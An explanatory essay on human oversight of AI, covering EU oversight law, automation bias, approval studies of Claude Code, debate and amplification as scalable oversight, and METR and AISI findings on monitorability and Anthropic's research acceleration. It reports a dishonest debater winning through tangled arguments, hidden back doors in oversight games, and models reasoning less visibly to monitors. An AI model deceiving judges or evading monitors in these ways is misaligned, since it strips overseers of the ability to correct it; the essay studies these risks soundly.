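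As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since July 2026, moved the starting date for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a system for a listed use that is on the market before the 2027 date will have to comply only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. An employer could therefore buy a hiring tool in November 2027 and use it for years without Article 14 applying. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

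The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay mainly to the late arrival of technical standards and of the national bodies meant to check compliance. The amendment also softened the training duty on providers and deployers, who previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI and now have to take measures to support that knowledge. This could weaken oversight, because someone who doesn't know how a system tends to fail is unlikely to know when to stop it.

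### Article 22 of the GDPR

An older EU rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), is already in force. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An automatic refusal of an online loan application is a standard example. Such decisions are allowed if a contract requires them, a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. Where the basis is a contract or consent, the person can still give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

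Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system, whether or not they take part in each decision. Article 22 restricts only decisions made "solely" by automated means, so a bank might hope to escape it by having an employee click "confirm" on every refusal.

The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The Court of Justice also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected doesn't invoke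 it.

Britain's version of the rule, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*, counts a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. This wording covers decisions where an employee only clicks "confirm", but leaves regulators to work out what "meaningful" requires. The European Commission proposed changing the EU's Article 22 in 2025. A draft from the Council, where national governments negotiate, appeared to drop the change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the digital rights network EDRi.

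### Why it is hard to supervise a machine

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about people who supervise automated industrial processes. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, and then leave people whatever the designers couldn't work out how to automate. What remains is mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails, and automation makes both harder:

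- **Taking over.** An operator who only watches gets no practice. The operator also has to step in when something has already gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal running.
- **Watching.** Even a motivated person can't pay close attention for much more than half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens.
- **Judging.** A company may install a machine because it makes better decisions than the operator, and then ask the operator to check those decisions. If the machine considers more factors than a person can follow, the operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

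These problems get worse as the machine improves, because the operator has to intervene less often. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training their operators. Evidence from aviation partly supports her, since automation weakened pilots' ability to diagnose failures but left their manual skills mostly intact.

Cars have a similar problem. *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024) describes an "unsafe valley" between cars that need the driver's full attention and cars that can drive themselves under certain conditions. Between the two, the car still depends on the driver, but the driver has too little to do to stay alert.

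Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, as when a nurse doesn't check on a patient whose risk score is low. In a commission error, a person follows the machine's advice despite evidence against it, as when a doctor prescribes a recommended drug to a patient whose chart lists an allergy to it. Training people to follow alerts promptly could reduce neither error and might make the second more common.

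### What people do with wrong advice

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested how people respond when an AI is available but wrong. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and always let them decline to answer. They chose these questions because the AI in the experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got them wrong.

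In the first experiment, people without AI said "I don't know" or left the answer blank 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could ask the AI. In a repeat, the figures were 44% and 3%. The other three experiments also varied whether people gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, with no gain or loss for declining. In the last experiment, people saw the AI's answer without asking for it.

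| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined: no AI | Declined: AI | Correct: no AI | Correct: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, AI on request | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, AI on request | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, AI on request | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, AI on request | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, AI shown automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, AI shown automatically | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

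Across the groups with no money at stake, accuracy was 27.5% without AI and 9.2% with it. The AI therefore displaced right answers that people would otherwise have given, as well as filling in blanks. In the second experiment, with no money at stake, people's average confidence was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

With money at stake, people asked the AI less often and got more answers right, but they still did much worse than people without AI. Based on the averages from the third experiment, a person with AI would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions, a person without it about 3 cents, and a person who declined every question nothing.

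Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following the AI's advice can't have been sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But nobody had told the participants that the AI was bad at these questions, and people who know little about a film might reasonably expect an AI to know more. We therefore can't use the experiments to estimate how often AI misleads people in ordinary use, where it is right much more often. Some stronger models that the researchers tried got most of the six questions right. But a reviewer has to catch the errors of a generally reliable machine and, like the participants, gets no warning of them.

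### Approving commands one at a time

Anthropic tested a more typical oversight task with Claude Code, its AI agent for programming, which can take actions such as running commands or deleting files. By default, Claude Code used to require the user to approve each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced one approval request with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command.

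The testers blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands. Their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, an automated check that reviews each action instead of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands.

Having a person review whatever auto mode let through would have raised the share of commands blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers blocked just six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. If the testers' catches had been unrelated to auto mode's, the testers would have blocked about 16 of the 116, so the commands auto mode missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

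Anthropic ran the study to support a change to its own product. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and a developer protecting a real database would probably check more carefully. The comparison also leaves out false alarms, so a check that blocked everything would score 100%. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of these requests, but most are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. The drop to 5% is better evidence that people stop reading.

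### A reviewer's time as volume grows

Suppose a benefits office uses a model to decide claims, and one employee has six hours a day to review its decisions. The model gets 5% of claims wrong. Reading a file properly catches 80% of errors but takes three minutes, so the employee can read 120 files a day. Suppose the employee could instead glance at every file and catch 5% of errors, as the testers' reviews did late in a session.

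| Claims a day | Time available per claim | Wrong decisions | Caught by reading 120 files properly | Caught by glancing at every file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 3 minutes | 6 | 4.8 | 0.3 |
| 600 | 36 seconds | 30 | 4.8 | 1.5 |
| 3,600 | 6 seconds | 180 | 4.8 | 9 |

At 120 claims a day, the reviewer catches most of the errors. At 600, the best available method catches 16%. At 3,600, glancing at claims catches more errors than reading them carefully, but 171 wrong decisions still go out with a human's approval. In all three cases, the office can truthfully tell a claimant that a person was responsible for reviewing the decisions.

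The office could hire 30 reviewers to read all 3,600 files, but this might use up much of what it saved by automating. It could also have a program pick out the files most likely to contain errors. At 600 claims a day, if the 120 files it picked contained half of all errors, the reviewer would catch 12 a day instead of 4.8. The reviewer should still read some of the other files at random, because otherwise nobody will find out which errors the program misses.

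A better model reduces the harm but makes the reviewer's job duller. If only 0.5% of decisions are wrong, someone who reads 120 files a day will encounter about three errors a week. Bainbridge's point about attention then applies, so the assumption that careful reading catches 80% of errors looks optimistic.

### How people supervise AI agents in practice

Before Anthropic changed the default, it measured how users were supervising Claude Code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving any actions in about 20% of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions, this rose to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from when it starts until it stops.)

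Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching for trouble instead of approving each step. That is plausible, and watching for trouble could be a better use of their attention. But the figures compare users with different amounts of experience, and people who run 750 sessions within a few months of signing up are unlikely to be typical. Also, not all interruptions are corrections. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing context or correct something, while 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The data doesn't show how many serious mistakes the users missed.

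Claude also stopped to ask for clarification, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. When Claude stopped itself, the most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35%), and only 11% of these stops were to get approval before acting. Such questions help with decisions the agent recognises as uncertain, but not with mistakes it makes confidently.

On Anthropic's service for outside developers, a human was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones such as writing a compiler. People may be supervising least closely where the work is hardest to check. Claude classified the actions and sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so both figures are upper limits. Nearly half of these actions were in software engineering, where a developer can often test the result. Anthropic acknowledges that supervision may develop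 differently in law, medicine or finance, where checking an answer can take as much expertise as producing it.

By the summer of 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions were starting with permission checks switched off, so for many users the realistic alternative to an automated check was no check. In August, Anthropic began making auto mode the default. If auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions again. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

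### When oversight rules protect the machine

A weak reviewer may catch a few errors, but Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that oversight rules can do damage by making it acceptable to use a bad system. Of the 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents he examined, 20 restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 stressed that staff must be free to use their own judgement, and 7 called for "meaningful" human involvement.

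Rules that apply to "solely" automated decisions give agencies a reason to add someone who just rubber-stamps the system's output. Giving that person real discretion doesn't reliably keep the system under control either. Green cites a study in which London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. In several parts of the United States, judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Some of those overrides may have reflected facts that the score left out, but this is a less convincing defence of the racial gap.

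Green's best evidence that oversight leads people to accept flawed tools comes from two American court cases. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin both allowed risk scores in sentencing because judges could decide how much weight to give them. The Wisconsin court acknowledged that the tool was imperfect. Officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, defended a tool that predicts risks to children by pointing out that staff could overrule it. Each argument for using a tool relied partly on human oversight, so it mattered a great deal whether the people involved could really correct the tool.

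Without the promise of human review, governments might still have adopted these tools, with even less protection. Green's claim that people can't reliably oversee algorithms is too broad if it means they never can. The endoscopists in Campagner and colleagues' analysis, for example, made considerably more good overrides than bad ones. But an agency that relies on human review to justify a tool should have to show that the review works.

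### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that the human operator of an automated system may absorb the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

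In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while driving itself. Flemisch and colleagues describe it as the first such death, and note that the operator's complacency was central to the official investigation. The operator, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, had been looking at her phone. Investigators also found that the software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and that Uber supervised its operators poorly. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, and the operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

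The safety driver was partly to blame, because she could have watched the road. But Uber had given her a job that people are known to do badly, and it had far more power than she did to change the software, the staffing and the supervision. The investigators spread the blame more widely than the criminal courts did.

Article 14 might not prevent this. A provider could try to meet the requirement on automation bias largely by warning about the bias in the instructions. If a reviewer with six seconds per case then approves a bad decision, the warning becomes evidence against the reviewer.

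"Meaningful human control" is an attempt to say what is missing in such cases. Flemisch and colleagues trace the term to the debate over autonomous weapons. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018):

- **Tracking.** The system's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation.
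- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and also understands their own moral responsibility for its effects.

The Uber car failed the tracking condition. Everyone involved would have wanted it to brake for a pedestrian wherever she crossed, but the software wasn't designed to do that. It's also doubtful that the car met the tracing condition, because the engineers presumably understood the software best, while the company relied on the operator to prevent a crash. The shop software that blocks a refund for a customer who was in hospital also fails the tracking condition if the shop's managers would have wanted to make an exception.

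Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. A well-designed automatic brake could meet both if its engineers understood its limits and accepted responsibility for them. A system with a human operator and a stop button could still fail both if the operator doesn't understand the machine. The conditions are hard to measure, though, and people may disagree about whose reasons should count. For example, a benefits system might closely track a minister's wish to cut spending while largely ignoring claimants' reasons.

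### When a reviewer does help

A reviewer is most useful when they have information the machine lacks. Green cites an evaluation of the Allegheny tool in which staff overrode many of its errors. The staff could also consider what the caller had reported about the family, which gave them a basis for doubting a score. Someone who sees only a score and an "approve" button has no such basis. Whether the reviewer's knowledge is enough depends on whether good overrides outnumber bad ones, a requirement called human correction.

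It may also help to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. The radiologists in the knee study did this and mostly kept their own answers, right or wrong, whereas the people in the film experiments usually went along with the AI. But the radiologists, unlike the film viewers, were experts, which may also explain the difference. Recording a first judgement makes every case take longer.

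People probably pay more attention when they have fewer, larger decisions to make. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of requests to approve single actions. Some of those rejections must reflect the user's taste rather than an error by Claude. Still, a person who reads one plan before the work starts can question its purpose, which is hard to do when reviewing the 60th request to run a command.

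Reviewers also need a reason to care about accuracy, along with the time and authority to act on it. When money was at stake in the last film experiment, people with AI got twice as many answers right. Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier research in which holding people accountable for accuracy made them rely less on automation. But if an employer punishes every missed error and still allows only six seconds per case, reviewers become a moral crumple zone, blamed for errors they had little chance to catch.

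Article 14 requires a second reviewer for face matches. This adds little if both reviewers make the same mistakes, which may happen when they compare the same two blurred photographs.

When errors are rare, an employer can plant some to test whether reviewers catch them. Airport security does this by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans of passengers' bags, which gives screeners practice and shows how many weapons they miss. Green proposes that government agencies should have to publish evidence that their form of oversight works, and win public approval, before they use an algorithm for important decisions. A benefits office could get some of that evidence in a month by mixing 100 files with known errors into a reviewer's normal workload and counting how many are sent back.

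## Can people with AI assistants oversee stronger AI?

Planting errors in a reviewer's workload only works if someone already knows which files are wrong. For a growing share of what AI produces, such as a long proof or a new way of training models, nobody knows the answers in advance, and a person working alone could not find them in a reasonable time. Scalable oversight is a set of methods that use AI to help people judge AI work they could not judge alone. The overseer is then also a human-machine hybrid, and its job is to steer another system.

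Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, both at OpenAI in 2018, co-wrote the papers that introduced the two best-known methods, amplification and debate.

### Amplification

Some tasks are too complicated for a person to evaluate directly. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed building up the evaluation from answers to easier questions. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a simple version, which works roughly like this:

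1. A person takes a hard question, splits it into smaller ones and puts those to a model.
2. The person combines the model's answers into an answer to the original question.
3. Developers train the model to give that combined answer directly.
4. The person moves on to a harder question, with the improved model as the assistant.

Suppose a hospital manager has to decide whether a new payroll program is safe to install. The manager can't read all 50,000 lines of code, but can ask an AI model whether each of five parts handles bank details correctly, and then combine the five answers. Once the model has learned to give the combined answer by itself, the manager can ask it five questions of that size. After six rounds, one answer from the model covers as much as 15,625 of the original small ones. The method might work because the questions grow while the manager never has to weigh more than five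 answers at a time.

It can also fail in several ways. Small errors add up. If a conclusion depends on 100 smaller answers, and each has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is only 37%. Asking each question twice is of limited help because copies of the same model tend to repeat the same mistakes, and the third step then trains those mistakes into the next assistant. Some questions also don't split well. For example, two parts of the payroll program may each be safe alone but leak bank details when they exchange data.

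*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* adds "intermittent oversight", in which the person and their AI assistant also inspect the model whenever training changes it. This could catch a bad tendency before the next round of training builds on it, provided the assistant doesn't have the same tendency.

Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on algorithmic problems, using a simple program in place of the person, and the model learned complex behaviour efficiently. This is decent evidence that the training procedure works, but it provides little evidence about whether people can break the questions they care about into smaller ones.

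### Debate

In debate, two AIs have a reason to find the right way to split the question, so the person doesn't have to. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two AIs take turns making short statements about a question, and a human judge then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each AI benefits from exposing the other's errors.

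Suppose two AIs disagree about the total of a company's 1,024 payments, and the judge has no time to add them up. She asks each AI for the totals of the first half and the second half. If each AI's two figures add up to its overall total, the AIs must disagree about at least one half. She picks a half they disagree about and asks them to split it again. After ten rounds they disagree about a single payment, which she can look up. If one AI has been honest throughout, this shows her where the other lied.

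Irving and colleagues supported this with an analogy from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge who can do only a modest amount of checking can settle the problems in the class NP, where a right answer comes with a short proof. If two perfect debaters help the same judge, she can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is far larger than NP.

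*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the formal guarantees for debate treat the human's judgements as correct by definition, though real judges make mistakes. Its own guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out a check wrongly. If a check passes a false claim half the time and the person makes a mistake on one check in ten, a false claim passes one check at most 60% of the time and ten independent checks at most about 0.6% of the time. But if every mistake on a true claim makes that check fail, a true claim passes all ten only 35% of the time, so the person has to tolerate a few failures or repeat some checks.

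The honest AI might also lose. Beth Barnes and Christiano reported in 2020 that a dishonest debater could build an argument so long and tangled that the honest one knew it was wrong but couldn't find the faulty step. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) observes that even if the honest AI finds the flaw, exposing it helps only if the judge recognises it as one. The paper tested whether rhetorical tricks give one side an advantage on questions with known answers, and concludes that judges' biases undermine the method. Automation bias could make this worse if a judge defers to whichever AI sounds more certain.

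### Early tests

In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, tried about the simplest form of scalable oversight by letting people chat with a model they knew to be unreliable. The participants answered difficult multiple-choice exam questions and questions about long texts they had little time to read. They did substantially better than either the model alone or people without it, a synergy that most experiments on people and AI have failed to find. But the model was not far ahead of the participants on these questions, so the result doesn't show what happens when the model is much stronger.

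In 2024, OpenAI tested a more specialised assistant, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise code, partly by having people insert bugs for it to find. The critic caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, and on naturally occurring errors, people preferred its criticisms to human ones 63% of the time. The critic also reported problems that didn't exist. People working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and raised fewer false alarms, so their contribution was now to reject false reports rather than to find bugs.

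In 2022 experiments, debates of only one or two turns did not significantly improve human judges' accuracy, according to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023). Michael and colleagues ran longer debates between people who had read a short story and could quote from it, while the judges saw only the quoted passages. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) ran similar debates between AI models. Irving and colleagues' original test had used no people. Two AI agents revealed a few pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier, which had to identify the digit.

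| Test | Judge | Compared with | Accuracy in that comparison | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues | Classifier, 6 pixels | No debate | 59.4% | 88.9% |
| Irving and colleagues | Classifier, 4 pixels | No debate | 48.2% | 85.2% |
| Michael and colleagues | People | One adviser | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | No help | 60% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | Weaker AI model | No help | 48% | 76% |

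The gains are large, but the tests favored debate. The single adviser in Michael and colleagues' comparison had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, whereas a real assistant would presumably be right more often. Many of the judges' errors came from the adviser obscuring the relevant evidence.

The judges also couldn't see the text. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) notes that most of the good results for debate come from experiments that kept reference material from the judge, and calls this barrier artificial. Someone overseeing an advanced AI system may have every file and still not understand them. If a judge can't see the text, an AI can quote the right sentence, but a quotation doesn't help a judge who can't understand it. The paper suggests a procedure modelled on mediation, in which the AIs work together to resolve their disagreement instead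 of trying to win.

### Stronger tests in 2025 and 2026

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) compared judges' answers with what they had believed beforehand. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), while a single expert arguing for one answer produced no significant gain. Weighted voting worked best for groups of human judges, raising their accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. No way of combining several AI judges significantly improved accuracy, even as their number grew.

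This is encouraging for human judges, because debate moved people away from mistaken beliefs. But they were still wrong about 42% of the time, and the evidence is only moderately strong. Although debate produced a significant gain and a single expert did not, it would take a direct comparison of the two to establish that debate is better.

The result for AI judges matters because training a model can take a huge number of judgements, and companies would like to use AI judges instead of people, who are slow and expensive. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. It finds that debate helps a weaker judge decide which of a stronger model's answers to reward in training. The papers don't flatly contradict each other, since a judge might give better rewards on average without reliably overcoming a false belief. Still, anyone planning to remove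 people from the process should probably want to know first whether AI judges can be relied on.

All of these experiments involve a limited gap in ability between the judge and the AI. Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) studied how oversight changes as the gap grows, using four games that each set an overseer against a stronger system. When the overseer was 400 points weaker on a scale like the one used in chess, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate, but only about 9% to 14% of the time in the other three games, which included finding a hidden back door in code. These rates allow for a chain of overseers, in which a weak model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still. Success rates fell further as the system at the top got stronger.

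These figures come from games and a mathematical model fitted to them, so a company shouldn't treat them as its own chance of failure. They are still evidence that a method that works today may stop working as models become more capable.

### Who checks the work at an AI company?

AI companies have the most obvious need for scalable oversight. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models have gone in four years from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. At Anthropic, Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks, according to a critic's list reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

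Yet the companies don't seem to use debate or amplification for this. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading lab using such methods in production. Simpler AI checks, such as Claude Code's auto mode, are in daily use. The paper also reports no known research on how people could oversee the volume of code and experiments that automated AI research produces. It adds that techniques for containing an untrustworthy AI agent don't show when a company's research has become too automated to continue safely.

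METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated how fast this automation is going. It had access to Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and interviewed about 15 key staff. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes its main findings:

- Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.
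- On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the rate since October 2025 is 1.9 times the earlier one (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).
- Faster growth in computing power does not explain the change. AI's contribution to the research probably explains most of it.
- AI mainly assists researchers and rarely contributes on its own, though there are signs that this will soon change.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. The benchmark index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow.

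Anthropic employees using the strongest internal model gave a much higher figure, saying in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered the polls very weak evidence. Even a real twelvefold gain on the work AI does might only double productivity overall. If AI does 55% of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job takes about half as long, and roughly nine-tenths of the remaining time goes to the unchanged part. If that part includes checking the AI's work, the company has a strong incentive to automate the checking too. Meanwhile, researchers who hand the rest of the work to AI may lose some of the skill they need to check it.

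Outsiders can't easily check METR's conclusions. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions, saying that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. That is a fair reason, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

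### Is the risk low, and would anyone notice if it weren't?

METR also reviewed two parts of a risk report that Anthropic had published in August. The first review, on 20 October, covered misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples missing from the public version, METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

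METR agreed that the risk was low because the model's abilities were limited. If the reason had been good oversight, the same oversight might also work for the next model. But limited ability will stop keeping the risk low as models improve, and Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed on 5 November. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. It also judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall. Any overseer would need to know how fast the company was moving, and even the company's own account appears to have understated this.

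The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before their release. It is interested in monitorability, which its *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how far people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Developers commonly have one AI model monitor another by reviewing its actions and the reasoning it writes down as it works.

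In May 2026 AISI warned, based partly on 25 expert interviews, that oversight was likely to erode unless someone intervened. By December it had test results. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. For example, models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. This matters for people who use an AI assistant to read another model's work, because they depend on that work being informative. AISI has not concluded that oversight is already failing everywhere.

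### Slowing the system to its overseers' pace

The varied responses that Ashby's law requires are little use if they come too late. If overseers can't keep up, a company can slow down the system they oversee. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued for advancing AI's capabilities slowly enough for risk prevention to keep up.

On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The aim was to improve security and alignment. He said that no particular incident prompted the delay and that the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied in January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related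 work and was moving more than 100 others. Smaller-scale research continued.

Anthropic will also try out a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, its researchers can study the new model, but Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants legislation to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and compared the idea to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

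The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, used its own model to estimate what these steps would achieve. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median estimate that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is so small because the rest of the research continues during the delay, and researchers can apply whatever they have learned since November to the January run.

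The waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply to one AI model after another. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated the effect on the arrival of superintelligence. They used the same forecasting model, so their figures are not independent confirmation.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
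|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | | | 126 days |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months | |

Gould and Bostock explain that even a long wait gains only a few months because the company continues its research with its previous model, which is only slightly worse. All of these estimates are very uncertain and assume that the waits continue throughout the period of rapid progress.

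WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland considers the steps helpful but thinks that getting to a very low risk would take many years of slowdown, probably with international agreement. Häggström (2026) is more critical in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 km/h to 50, and he now thinks slowing to 85 is a closer comparison.

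The estimate of two to three days measures how much later dangerous capabilities arrive, which differs somewhat from what the overseers gain. If 100 extra people spend six weeks on security and find a serious weakness, the delay was worthwhile even if the forecast barely changes. However, those people also have to keep up with the research that continued.

The waiting period is easier to compare with the time oversight takes. METR's investigation lasted 11 weeks, with unusual access and substantial help from Anthropic's staff. It covered the whole research programme, so studying one model might be quicker. Still, 14 days is a small fraction of 11 weeks, while 60 to 90 days is close to it. The Indian Express lists three unreleased models behind the acceleration, which finished training in July, between August and September, and between September and October. At least one, and probably two,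 finished training while METR was still investigating.

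## What keeps companies and states answerable as AI does more of their work?

Anthropic set its own waiting period and could drop it at any time. People outside a company or a state have to rely on other kinds of pressure, such as voting, suing, striking or shopping elsewhere. They also have influence because companies and states need their labour, taxes and cooperation. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI will weaken this need, and that votes and consumer choices will then count for less too.

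### Gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment is a slow and possibly permanent loss of human influence over economies, states and cultures. It can happen without any AI system plotting against anyone. According to Kulveit and colleagues, all three have served people fairly well largely because they couldn't run without people.

In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. A café sells coffee to people who can pay, and most of them can pay because somebody needs their work. If AI does that work instead, less money reaches these customers, and firms have less reason to make what customers want.

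A state needs people to pay taxes, serve in the army and police, and staff its offices. A government that depends on skilled taxpayers has a reason to fund schools. Soldiers can refuse orders, and clerks can interpret harsh rules kindly. Culture has also needed people. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out with them, but it could outlast them if AI systems wrote and spread most of what people read.

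The closest test is the "rentier state", which lives on oil or similar income and depends less on taxing its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues cite research suggesting that such states are freer to ignore their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. The comparison is about political power more than poverty. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) goes too far in claiming that most people in countries such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, since both are high-income countries. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a windfall. But Norway still taxes its citizens heavily, so its government has continued to depend on them.

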